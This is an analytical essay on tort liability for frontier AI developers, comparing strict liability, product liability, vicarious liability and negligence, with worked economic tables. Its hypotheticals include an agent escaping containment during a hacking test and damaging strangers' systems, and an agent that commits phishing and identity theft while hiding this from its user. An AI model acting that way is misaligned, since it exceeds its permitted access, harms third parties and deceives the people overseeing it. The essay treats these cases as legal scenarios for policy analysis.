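A federal appeals court used that reasoning in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A tank car full of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, had leaked in a rail yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. The railway argued that shipping such a chemical through a city was abnormally dangerous. Judge Richard Posner disagreed. The leak was probably due to poor maintenance or inspection, since the chemical had not eaten through the tank. He reasoned that the threat of negligence liability is enough when care would have prevented the accident.

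Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) answers this objection better than Porcaro's example does. Weil argues that engineers know how to run a nuclear power plant safely, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. If he is right, some developers will have accidents despite taking every known precaution.

A plaintiff would still have to show that the remaining risk is large, because even careful driving leaves some risk. A judge might not consider the one-in-a-thousand risk in the freight company's case highly significant, but would view the same odds very differently if the agent could disable a city's hospitals.

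The developer's defence could help the plaintiff. A developer that tells the court no precaution could have stopped the agent has largely proved that care cannot remove the risk. If it argues instead that good containment normally works, the plaintiff will ask why the developer's containment failed.

### Is frontier AI in common use?

Drivers are not strictly liable for accidents, partly because nearly everyone drives. Whether AI resembles driving depends on how a judge describes the activity, because many people use AI models but only a handful of companies train the most capable ones.

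Under the official commentary to section 20, an activity can be common even if only one company carries it out. Supplying electricity and gas, for example, counts as common because wires and mains reach most buildings in a community. The developer of a widely used chatbot could make the same argument, but it would be much less convincing for an unreleased model that the developer is testing for its ability to break into computers.

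Ramakrishnan expects even dangerous capabilities to become common. He cites an Anthropic co-founder's April 2026 prediction that freely downloadable Chinese models would match the company's newest hacking abilities within a year and a half. As more developers build such models, it becomes harder to argue that building them is unusual. The odd result would be that developers escape strict liability because the danger has spread.

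### Sellers, users and dangerous capabilities

Courts have generally applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case in which Oregon's highest court required the danger to come from the activity itself rather than from improper use. On that reasoning, a developer whose model helps a criminal would, like a gun maker, not be strictly liable under this doctrine.

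The developer in the freight company's case could not use this defence, because it was running the agent itself. A developer that lets anyone download a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, looks much more like a seller. A developer that runs the model on its own computers for paying customers is somewhere in between, because it keeps operating the model after each sale. Porcaro suggests making the hosting company and the user jointly liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either.

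A narrower version of the proposal would cover only harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but not from capabilities such as sending emails quickly. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw a line between these extremes. He compares a model that can attack infrastructure on its own with models that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, or only in simple code. These abilities differ in how much risk they create, and negligence law already weighs risk.

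This objection is weaker than it looks, because judges have long decided which activities are dangerous enough for strict liability. They decide for a whole class of activity, whereas a negligence jury has to assess each developer's precautions afresh. Still, supporters of applying the doctrine to software accept that it would be a large extension of existing law.

### The argument from social value

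Some nineteenth-century American judges rejected the *Rylands* rule because they feared it would harm industry. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), New York's highest court refused to hold the user of a steam boiler that exploded strictly liable, reasoning that "[w]e must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads."

Ramakrishnan makes this argument more precisely in his concern for people who benefit from AI without paying for it. In his example, a medical model suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, and the patient dies. A developer that had to pay in every such case, whether or not it was at fault, would have good reason not to offer diagnosis.

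Weil would reward the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes. He thinks it makes sense to excuse developers from paying for harm only if making them pay would reduce the benefits by more than it reduces the risk, and the government has no better way to reward the benefits.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about a particular request. Suppose a user asks for code that has many legitimate uses but could also injure someone. The developer gets the subsidy whether the model helps or refuses, but can be sued only if it helps. A subsidy that rewarded each useful capability in the right circumstances would take much expertise to run, and legislators are unlikely to create one.

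Ramakrishnan has the better argument about requests like that one. The argument is weaker in the freight company's case, where the agent was not serving anyone when it escaped. Tighter containment would have made the test slower or more expensive without taking anything away from users. Strict liability for dangerous in-house tests could therefore avoid much of the objection, although developers may run fewer tests if they become more expensive.

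### Defective products

Product liability developed from a concern about proof. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle broke in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of California's highest court wrote separately that manufacturers should be strictly liable, because an injured person rarely knows the manufacturing process well enough to identify what went wrong. The full court adopted his view in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a home power tool threw a piece of wood at its user's head.

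Courts now distinguish three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if the whole line is unreasonably dangerous, which a plaintiff often shows by pointing to a reasonable alternative design. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

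Liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict, but it rarely fits AI. Customers normally all use the same model, so a dangerous tendency appears in every copy. A copy corrupted during installation might qualify. In Ramakrishnan's view, a chatbot that encourages suicide probably would not, because its construction did not go wrong in the way the bottle's did. Warnings can help users, but one would never have reached the freight company.

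Most serious claims would therefore concern design, where the law is least strict. Under California's standard instruction on one form of design defect, jurors weigh the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. These are close to the quantities in Hand's formula, so if every safer design would cost more than the harm it avoided, the existing design is not defective under this test and the victims bear the loss, as they would under negligence. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 California case about the General Motors Blazer, in which the court reasoned that if the design was not defective, the company could not have been negligent in designing it.

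The two standards still differ in who has the burden of proof. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help a plaintiff who has no access to an AI company's internal information.

Some states also use a consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test can be stricter because a product may fail it even if no safer design was available. But Ramakrishnan cites scholarship finding that courts mostly rely on the test when the accident itself suggests carelessness.

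The test also works badly for victims who did not buy the product. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued a company that made fertiliser of the kind used in the bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Victims of an AI-assisted attack could lose for the same reason if the model did exactly what its user wanted. European law favours them more because its test is the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", and that person need not be the buyer.

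### Is a model a product?

A plaintiff who relies on any of these rules must first persuade the court that the model is a product. The traditional examples are physical goods. Software is intangible, its maker may change it every week, and customers often pay for access to it as they would for a service. But a company can supply the same program to millions of people who cannot inspect it, which was much of the reason for holding manufacturers strictly liable.

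A further difficulty is that the law may not treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose which mushrooms to eat, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be like a chart. A language model's answer about a mushroom resembles a page of the encyclopedia, but an AI agent that deletes a customer's files seems more like the failing software.

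Courts have disagreed about whether even simpler software is a product. In 2023, a California state judge held that social media platforms are not products, while a federal judge in the same state treated some of their features as products. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court held that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product. Judges have only begun to rule on chatbots. The European Union's revised product liability directive expressly includes software as a product.

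Even if every court treated models as products, the term "design" would still fit them awkwardly. Ramakrishnan points out that training is an automated search, in which developers discover a model's weights rather than design them. A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, is plausibly part of the design, but a failure to hire enough people to review suspicious activity is not. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor and leading supporter of product liability for AI whom he quotes, replies that plaintiffs can cite choices about data and testing in a product claim too. They can, but jurors would then be judging the company's procedures under a jury instruction about its product.

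In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that negligence, product liability, strict liability or legislation should govern, depending on how someone is using AI and what harm it causes.

### Treating the model as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The employee must still have committed a tort, which is often negligence, so the rule is strict only for the employer. An English judge set the traditional limit in *Joel v. Morison* (1834), under which the employer does not pay if the employee was on "a frolic of his own".

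Judge Henry Friendly took a broader view in a well-known American case, *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship had turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock. The wheels opened valves, the dock's tanks flooded, and the ship slid off its supports. The sailor was not doing anything for the Coast Guard, but Friendly held the government liable. He reasoned that an enterprise must answer for accidents "characteristic of its activities". The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) is narrower and excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

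An AI model is not a legal person, so under current law it cannot be an employee or commit a tort. Some proposals get around this by asking whether the same conduct would be a tort if a human had done it. Weil helped design one of them, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. He gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and hides this from the user. Under existing law, the victims have to identify a precaution the developer missed, which may be impossible.

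Under the bill, the victims would have to prove that the model's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it. They would also have to prove that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay. Some torts require a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive. If a court would infer that state of mind from a human's behaviour, it would have to presume the same of the model unless the developer rebutted the presumption.

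In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, published on 30 October 2026, Weil (2026) calls for changes that would make AI companies liable for both their systems' conduct and catastrophic risks. The Rhode Island bill serves the first aim. For the second, his earlier work proposes punitive damages for risks too large to insure. He has also argued that legislatures should act early, because developers will change their behaviour only if they expect to be liable, and courts cannot announce a rule before a case arrives. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published about a month later, also finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

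### Problems with the comparison to employees

The comparison works best for deliberate wrongs. If an agent hires a hitman or defrauds a customer, a court can fairly easily identify the tort a human would have committed. Ramakrishnan, who opposes vicarious liability overall, accepts that it has an advantage here because it could compensate victims of fraud and false imprisonment, whom ordinary negligence law often leaves without a remedy.

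Carelessness is harder to judge. Suppose a model tells someone a poisonous mushroom is safe because it relied on a faulty database. A court would have to decide whether the model's reliance on the database was reasonable. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer's liability should depend on the answer when the developer supplied the database.

Several scholars would instead compare a model's error rate with that of competent humans. This works for a while in a field such as medical diagnosis. But once most doctors use the model, they make the same errors it does, and the comparison becomes circular. There may be no suitable group of humans to compare with a general-purpose assistant that burns down a house while running the heating and appliances.

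Scope is also a problem. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and, in an unrelated conversation, defrauds a stranger. Under the Restatement of Agency, the fraud would probably be a frolic, outside the scope of employment. The stranger would have a better chance under Friendly's approach, since unexpected detours may be characteristic of AI agents. Neither approach easily covers a model that someone has downloaded and runs without the developer's involvement, because the model no longer acts on the developer's behalf.

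Vicarious liability could also distort a developer's choice of safeguards. A developer worried about cyberattacks might train its model to refuse suspicious requests, or it might check users' identities before giving them access. Identity checks could work better, but only training makes the model behave more "reasonably", so a rule based on the model's behaviour favours training. Ramakrishnan would use the comparison with human wrongs within negligence law, by giving developers a duty to take reasonable care not to release agents that behave in ways that would be wrongful if a human did the same. A careful developer would then not have to pay for the harm, which is the result Weil wants to avoid.

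Courts and legislatures have begun to reject the defense that an AI system acted on its own. According to the law firm Jones Walker, California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the statute does not create strict liability. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court described as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

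Attributing a model's conduct to a company does not by itself make the company strictly liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal refused to treat the airline's chatbot as separate from the airline, but it found the airline liable because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

### What the injured person still has to prove

Under strict liability, the victim must still show that the model caused the harm, and several companies may have contributed to it. One may have trained the model, another modified it, and a third used it. In the AXRP interview, Weil said a court would have to decide which of them had engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity. Strict liability would apply to those companies and negligence to the rest. In many states the victim could collect the whole award from any liable company, which could then seek contributions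 from the others.

The harm must also be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous, which is part of what lawyers call proximate cause. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened the mother mink on a fur farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. Washington's highest court refused to apply strict liability because people regard blasting as dangerous because of flying debris and shock waves, not because it might frighten animals. If a court held that testing hacking agents was abnormally dangerous, the freight company could rely on that ruling, but an employee who received bad medical advice from the same model could not.

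A claim may fail when a long chain of events separates the developer's conduct from the injury. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. But he does not think any court could plausibly hold Meta liable if Chinese developers learned from the model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system injured someone.

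Finally, the victim's loss must be one that the law will compensate. Section 20 covers only physical harm, meaning injury to people and damage to property. Porcaro acknowledges that this is a problem for his proposal, since hacks typically cause financial loss and data theft. He thinks courts might stretch the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects, and that state legislatures could extend it. Until that happens, the freight company's claim would again depend on whether corrupted bookings count as damaged property. If the agent had only copied the company's customer list, the company would probably have no claim under section 20.

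## Which standard should lead developers to spend more on safety?

In the simplest economic analysis, a developer spends the same amount on safety under negligence as under strict liability. This assumes that courts know how much care is worth taking and can see how much the developer took. Where courts cannot judge a precaution, as with much safety research, strict liability should lead to more spending. Negligence can lead to more spending when developers would not have to pay for all the harm they cause. If verdicts are hard to predict, negligence may lead developers to take too much care or too little.

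### The basic accident model

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell compared the incentives the two rules give to people whose activities endanger others. He left out legal costs and assumed that nobody minds risk for its own sake. In his simplest model, only the injurer can prevent accidents.

Suppose a developer spends x on care, and an accident costing L happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society's total expected cost is x + p(x)L. Let x* be the spending that minimizes this total.

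Under strict liability, the developer pays for its precautions and for every accident, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)L, and it chooses x*.

Suppose that under negligence, courts set the due-care level at x*. A developer that spends at least x* pays only for its precautions, so it has no reason to spend more than x*. If it spends less, it is liable for accidents, and its expected cost is x + p(x)L. This is at least x* + p(x*)L, the smallest possible total, and therefore more than x* alone, so the developer again chooses x*.

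The table applies this to the earlier example of a model that could cause a loss of $1,000 million.

| Safety spending | Chance of harm | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Developer's expected cost, negligence with due care at $40m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100m | $100m |
| $20m | 5% | $70m | $70m |
| $40m | 2% | $60m | $40m |
| $65m | 1% | $75m | $65m |

The developer spends $40 million under either rule. The rules differ only in who bears the residual risk, here $20 million of expected loss.

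Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), credits this result to Brown, who proved it in 1973. The survey also points out that a court applying strict liability has to measure only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also work out the ideal level of care and find out what the defendant actually did. If courts did this perfectly, everyone would take due care and no court would find anyone negligent. Since courts do find people negligent, at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

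### Precautions that courts cannot judge

Suppose a court can verify only the first $20 million of precautions, perhaps because that money pays for standard tests with written results and the next $20 million pays for research into why the model misbehaves. A court cannot enforce a standard it cannot check, so the due-care level falls to $20 million. Under negligence, the developer's expected costs for the four levels of spending become $100 million, $20 million, $40 million and $65 million, so it spends $20 million. Under strict liability, its expected costs are unchanged and it still spends $40 million. The chance of harm under negligence is now 5% instead of 2%, and society's expected cost is $10 million higher.

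Courts cannot observe some precautions, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, to use Shavell's example. His 1980 article likewise argues that negligence will lead a firm to do too little research into safety technology if the due-care standard does not cover how much it does.

This is a strong argument for strict liability in frontier AI, where many of the important precautions are research. Weil lists changes to a system's basic architecture, work on alignment (getting models to behave as intended), work on interpretability (understanding how they function internally) and testing a model before using it widely in-house. He thinks AI companies are better placed than anyone else to identify such measures. A court could look up a company's research budget, but it would struggle to decide whether the budget was large enough or spent on the right projects.

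Developers also differ in how cheaply they can reduce risk. Suppose one company could take the last step in the table, from a 2% chance of harm to 1%, for $8 million instead of $25 million. Under strict liability, the company would take that step because it would avoid $10 million of expected loss. Under negligence, it would stop at $40 million unless the court knew it could reduce risk so cheaply and set a higher standard for it alone.

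A developer partly controls what a court can verify because it decides what to record. If the plaintiff has to prove carelessness, poor records can protect a careless company. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on responsibility for harm caused by AI agents, argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logs. If courts held gaps in the record against the company, they could enforce more precautions under a negligence standard, though they would still have to decide how much research was enough.

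Weil also argues that liability works even when experts disagree about the risk, because payments depend on the harm that actually happens and nobody has to agree on a forecast beforehand. That is true of the payments, but a developer has to choose its safety spending before any harm occurs, and it will use its own forecast. Suppose it believes every probability in the table is ten times too high. Under strict liability, it expects a total cost of $10 million if it spends nothing on safety and $42 million if it spends $40 million, so it spends nothing. It would also spend nothing under negligence, because its expected damages of $10 million are less than the $40 million needed to meet the standard. Strict liability removes the need for courts and legislators to estimate the risk, but it relies heavily on the developer's estimate.

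### Harm that never leads to a payment

In the basic model, every victim of a liable developer collects full damages. But some victims of AI-assisted crime will never learn that AI was involved, and others will not be able to prove which company's AI was used.

Suppose the developer expects to pay for only half of the harm for which it is liable. Under strict liability, its expected costs at the four levels of spending become $50 million, $45 million, $50 million and $70 million, so it spends only $20 million. Under negligence, they become $50 million, $45 million, $40 million and $65 million, and it still spends $40 million, because meeting the due-care level frees it from all liability at once, a large saving even when damages are too low. In this example, the developer spends the right amount under strict liability only if it expects to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm, but under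 negligence it does so if it expects to pay for more than 40%. A developer that is mildly optimistic about its model, or that lacks the assets to pay in full, will respond in much the same way.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because victims are unlikely to collect for the same share of the harm under both rules. Plaintiffs in a negligence case must prove carelessness as well as causation, and some will fail. If victims would collect for 60% of the harm under strict liability and only 35% under negligence, the developer would spend $20 million under strict liability and nothing under negligence.

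Legal costs can also prevent valuable lawsuits. In Shavell's example, an accident costs the victim $100, a lawsuit would cost $200, and the injurer could spend $1 to reduce the chance of an accident from 100% to 1%. The victim will not sue, so the injurer does not spend the dollar, and society loses $100. If the victim were certain to sue, the injurer would spend the dollar, and the expected cost to society would be $4. Small harms to millions of chatbot users could follow this pattern unless the users can sue as a group. The problem may be worse under negligence, since each disputed case probably costs more when the parties must argue about care. But strict liability would bring more cases, and Shavell does not think theory can settle which rule has the higher legal costs overall.

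### When verdicts are hard to predict

A developer required to take "reasonable care" does not know exactly what a jury will demand. Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) analyzes how this uncertainty affects a firm that wants to keep its costs down.

Let q(x) be the probability that a court will find the firm negligent if it has spent x on care and an accident happens. The firm's expected cost is then x + q(x)p(x)L. Spending more on care lowers both probabilities. The firm gains less than society from a lower chance of an accident, because it might have escaped liability anyway, and this pushes it toward too little care. But it also gains from a lower chance of being found negligent, even though that makes nobody safer, which pushes it toward too much.

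Either effect can be larger. The next table adds a fifth option to the example, spending $45 million to reduce the chance of harm to 1.8%. The extra $5 million avoids only $2 million of expected loss, so it is not worth spending.

| Safety spending | Expected loss | Chance of a negligence verdict, fairly predictable courts | Developer's expected cost | Chance of a negligence verdict, unpredictable courts | Developer's expected cost |
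|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100m | 100% | $100m | 70% | $70m |
| $20m | $50m | 100% | $70m | 50% | $45m |
| $40m | $20m | 50% | $50m | 40% | $48m |
| $45m | $18m | 10% | $46.8m | 35% | $51.3m |
| $65m | $10m | 0% | $65m | 20% | $67m |

Under negligence, the developer spends $45 million when courts are fairly predictable, which is slightly too much, because a little extra care makes a verdict against it much less likely. When courts are unpredictable, it spends $20 million, because extra care hardly improves its chances. Under strict liability, it would spend $40 million in both cases.

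Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, concludes that too much care is the more likely result unless verdicts vary very widely. Verdicts about frontier AI may vary that widely, at least until courts have decided several cases about similar models. A developer also cannot fully control its staff, so an engineer may make a mistake despite good procedures. Shavell finds that this has much the same effect as uncertainty about how a court will rule, and gives a firm a reason to take more care than the standard requires.

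These results assume that a negligent firm pays for all the harm that follows. Kahan and Grady, whose reply Schwartz describes, argue that it should pay only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. Kahan's example is a fence around a cricket ground. Suppose the ideal height is ten feet but courts wrongly demand eleven. An owner who had to pay for every injury would probably build to eleven feet. But if the owner had to pay only for injuries that the extra foot would have prevented, he would build to ten, because the extra foot costs more than those injuries. If Kahan and Grady are right, uncertainty can reduce care but cannot make it excessive.

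Schwartz finds their argument persuasive in principle, but suspects that courts often ignore it when nobody can tell which accidents better care would have prevented. With AI, whether anyone can tell may depend on the records. If logs show that a missing monitor would have caught the agent, the court can treat the case like one where an eleven-foot fence would have stopped the ball.

Without such records, the plaintiff has to show that due care would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and a developer could exploit this. Suppose due care costs $40 million and reduces the chance of harm to 2%, while spending $25 million reduces it to 4%. If the developer spent $25 million, due care would have prevented exactly half of the resulting accidents, so no plaintiff could meet the test, and the developer would save $15 million. Shavell discusses an alternative in which the defendant pays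 a share of the loss equal to the probability that it was the cause. If the developer had to pay half of the $40 million expected loss, falling short would cost it $45 million in total, so it would prefer to spend $40 million on due care.

Strict liability, however, depends more than negligence does on courts getting causation right. If courts blamed a chatbot for injuries that would have happened without it, a strictly liable developer would pay for them all. It might spend too much on precautions or withdraw a useful product. Under negligence, the developer could avoid those payments by taking due care, as long as courts judged its care correctly.

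It is unclear how much any of this matters in practice. Schwartz knew of no evidence on how often courts set the wrong standard or how firms respond when they do.

### Whether to release the model at all

A developer decides whether to release a model as well as how carefully to prepare it. Suppose a release would earn $50 million before safety spending and damages. Under strict liability, the developer's lowest expected cost is $60 million, so it doesn't release the model because it would expect to lose $10 million. Under negligence, it spends $40 million on care and releases the model for a profit of $10 million. If the release is also worth $50 million to society, releasing the model leaves society $10 million worse off.

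In this case negligence leads to $40 million of safety spending and strict liability leads to none, yet strict liability gives the better result. Safety spending is therefore an incomplete measure of how well a rule controls risk. Risk also depends on how many risky models developers train, how often they test them and how widely they release them. Economists call this the activity level, and analysing it was the main contribution of Shavell's 1980 article.

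In Shavell's example, a careful driver under a negligence rule pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so may go for a drive "on a mere whim" although each trip puts pedestrians at some risk. By contrast, if taxi firms are strictly liable, fares include the expected cost of accidents and people take fewer taxis. Similarly, if the developer in the example sold a million subscriptions, strict liability for the remaining $20 million of expected loss would add $20 to the price of each. Customers who valued the service at less than the full price would not buy it.

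The calculation changes if the release also benefits people who don't pay the developer. If it were worth $65 million to society but earned the developer only $50 million, strict liability would stop a release that ought to go ahead.

Courts usually leave the activity level out of the negligence standard because it is hard to judge how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. But Shavell points out that activity is special only because the due-care standard omits it. This matters to the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan over whether a court could treat the release itself as careless. If courts did, negligence would also stop the $50 million release, because the developer would be liable for any harm that followed. If courts keep to the narrower questions that Weil expects, only strict liability would stop it.

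Courts could also discourage risky activities indirectly by demanding more care than would otherwise be worthwhile. If they set the due-care level at $55 million, the developer could not profit from the $50 million release. But another developer whose equally risky model would earn $100 million would still release it, and would spend $15 million more on precautions than they were worth. Shavell finds that a somewhat higher standard is still better than the usual one when courts have no other way to control activity.

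The same reasoning helps explain why the law has reserved strict liability for activities such as blasting. Blasting is distinctive and dangerous, while its victims are mostly going about their ordinary lives, so it makes sense to discourage the blasting rather than what the victims are doing. Testing a hacking agent in-house fits this description well. However, Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) criticises courts for also requiring that the activity be uncommon. The accident model supports this criticism, because a developer under negligence ignores the risk that remains after it takes reasonable care, however many competitors it has.

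### What users and strangers can do for themselves

Victims can often reduce the harm too. The freight company from the earlier example could keep backup copies of its bookings, and a user can check an agent's work before relying on it.

If a developer always had to pay in full, victims would have no financial reason to take such precautions. Strict liability therefore usually comes with a defence of contributory negligence. In the version Shavell analyses, careless victims recover nothing. With that defence, both sides take proper care if courts set both standards correctly. The same is true under negligence, because the victims of a careful developer bear their own losses.

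Activity levels are harder to control on both sides. Strict liability with the defence gives careful victims no reason to limit how often they expose themselves to the risk, and negligence gives careful injurers no reason to limit how often they create it. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on harm and care can solve both problems, since each side would have to bear the whole loss. The better rule controls whichever side's activity matters more. When an agent escapes from a test and damages strangers' systems, the developer's activity clearly matters more, because nobody would want the strangers to give up using computers.

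The answer is less clear for users, because they decide how often to use a model and what for. Shavell contrasts restaurant meals with lawn mowers. A restaurant can include the risk of food poisoning in the price of each meal, so customers pay more when they eat out more. A mower company can charge for the risk only once, and if it must pay for any injury, the buyer has no reason to mow less often. A developer that charges for each unit of text a model processes is like the restaurant. One that sells unlimited use for a flat monthly fee is closer to the mower company, and strict liability would give its customers little reason to limit risky uses.

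Users can also influence a developer through what they buy. If they knew exactly how risky each company's model was, they would pay less for the dangerous ones, and developers would take proper care without any liability. If they knew only the average risk, a developer would gain nothing by being safer than its rivals, and some form of liability would be needed. If they also misjudged the average, negligence would still produce proper care, but people would buy too much or too little of the product. Strict liability would correct this by including the risk in the price, but only for harm that money can compensate, so it would not help someone who underestimated a risk of death.

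Most chatbot users probably misjudge the risk or know it only roughly, but they can switch to a competitor after a bad experience. Weil stresses that third parties have no such influence over the developer, because they buy nothing from it. His case for strict liability is therefore strongest for harm to them.

### Dividing liability between developers and deployers

Companies that deploy frontier models in their own products control some precautions that the developer does not. Suppose a travel company could spend $1 million on human approval and prevent most harmful payments by its booking agent, while the developer would have to spend $10 million on extra training to prevent as many. Making the developer alone strictly liable would give the travel company no direct reason to add human approval. The developer could require human approval by contract or charge less to customers that use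 it, but only if the developer can check that they do. Under negligence, a court could hold each company to the precautions it controls, if the court knew what those were.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours making developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents outside ordinary product claims. Exclusive liability gives victims a single company to sue and gives the developer the whole incentive to prevent these accidents, up to the limit. It suits accidents that only the developer could have prevented, such as a model escaping during training, better than accidents that depend on how a deployer set up the model.

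*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this supply chain mathematically. One developer supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm then decides whether to add its own safety training and, finally, how much to sell. Tsoy first assumes that only the firms bear the losses from accidents, through fines or damage to their reputations.

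In Tsoy's model, the cost of serving a customer is a + b/n^β. The term a includes accident costs that no amount of training can remove. The term b/n^β shrinks as n, the effective amount of safety training, increases, and β determines how quickly. The developer's training helps every firm, but it suits each firm's needs less well than the firm's own data would.

Even without liability, the developer has some reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model. It may still invest too little, because when it bargains with each firm separately, the firm keeps part of the benefit. The firms would gain as a group by paying for more safety, but separate bargaining does not lead them to do so. When firms do their own training, competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because each invests partly to gain an advantage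 over its rivals.

Tsoy then makes the developer liable for accidents as well. This directly raises the value of preventing accidents, because each one now costs the developer more. It also indirectly lowers that value, because higher costs reduce sales and profits, and safety work pays off less when it protects a smaller business.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose no one would pay more than $1 for the service, and the costs that training cannot reduce are 50 cents, which leaves a margin of 50 cents. Accidents add another 2 cents of costs that training can reduce. In Tsoy's model, the incentive to invest in safety is proportional to the margin multiplied by the reducible cost, here 50 × 2 = 100. If new liability adds 1 cent of reducible cost and 5 cents of irreducible cost, the product rises to 45 × 3 = 135, and investment goes up. If it adds the same 1 cent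 of reducible cost but 20 cents of irreducible cost, the product falls to 30 × 3 = 90, and investment goes down.

If the law merely moves existing liability from the firms to the developer, however, safety investment and profits stay the same, and only the fees change. For example, if a firm used to expect $3 million a year in damages and the developer now has to pay $1 million of that, the developer raises the firm's fee by $1 million.

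This depends on the developer and each firm bargaining over the firm's safety training as well as the fee, as they do in this version of the model. They can then agree on the best combination however the law divides the damages. A developer could probably negotiate this way with a large bank, but it cannot with thousands of small customers who accept standard terms. For those customers, the division of liability is likely to affect how much care each side takes. The division also matters to strangers, because they may be able to collect from a large developer but not from a small firm.

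In Tsoy's model, accident costs arise however careful the companies were, so they resemble strict liability. The closest equivalent to a due-care level is a legal minimum for safety, which Tsoy analyses as regulation and assumes the government enforces perfectly. A minimum below what companies already do changes nothing, a higher one increases investment, and one that is too high may drive the developer out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari instead found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) that a weak minimum could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that AI does not let one firm drive out the rest.

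When Tsoy adds several competing developers, their fees fall but their investment in safety does not change. These developers compete on price, however, and none of them gains by releasing a model first. A race could change the comparison between strict liability and negligence. In the earlier example, a three-month delay that reduced the chance of harm from 2% to 0.5% was worth its $12 million cost. Now suppose the delay would cost the developer $18 million because some customers would move to an equally careful rival. Under strict liability, the developer would release on schedule, because it would expect to pay $20 million in damages if it did and to lose $23 million if it waited ($18 million in lost profit and $5 million in damages). Under negligence, if courts treated the delay as part of due care, waiting would cost it only the $18 million, so it would wait.

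## What happens when the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

A developer has too little reason to prevent harm that it could never pay for. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Being judgment-proof weakens a developer's incentive to take care under both standards, but a smaller shortfall in assets can weaken it under strict liability, so a developer with limited assets may spend more on safety under negligence.

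Some people inside the leading companies expect a very large accident. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately planned how to handle the backlash to a catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water.

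### How limited assets change the incentive

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer with $30,000, who treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one because either would take everything he has. The next table applies this reasoning to the model that could cause a $1,000 million loss, with due care again costing $40 million. It shows the developer's safety spending plus the damages it expects to pay.

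| Safety spending | Chance of harm | Strict liability, can pay $500m | Negligence, can pay $500m | Strict liability, can pay $200m | Negligence, can pay $200m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $50m | $50m | $20m | $20m |
| $20m | 5% | $45m | $45m | $30m | $30m |
| $40m | 2% | $50m | $40m | $44m | $40m |
| $65m | 1% | $70m | $65m | $67m | $65m |

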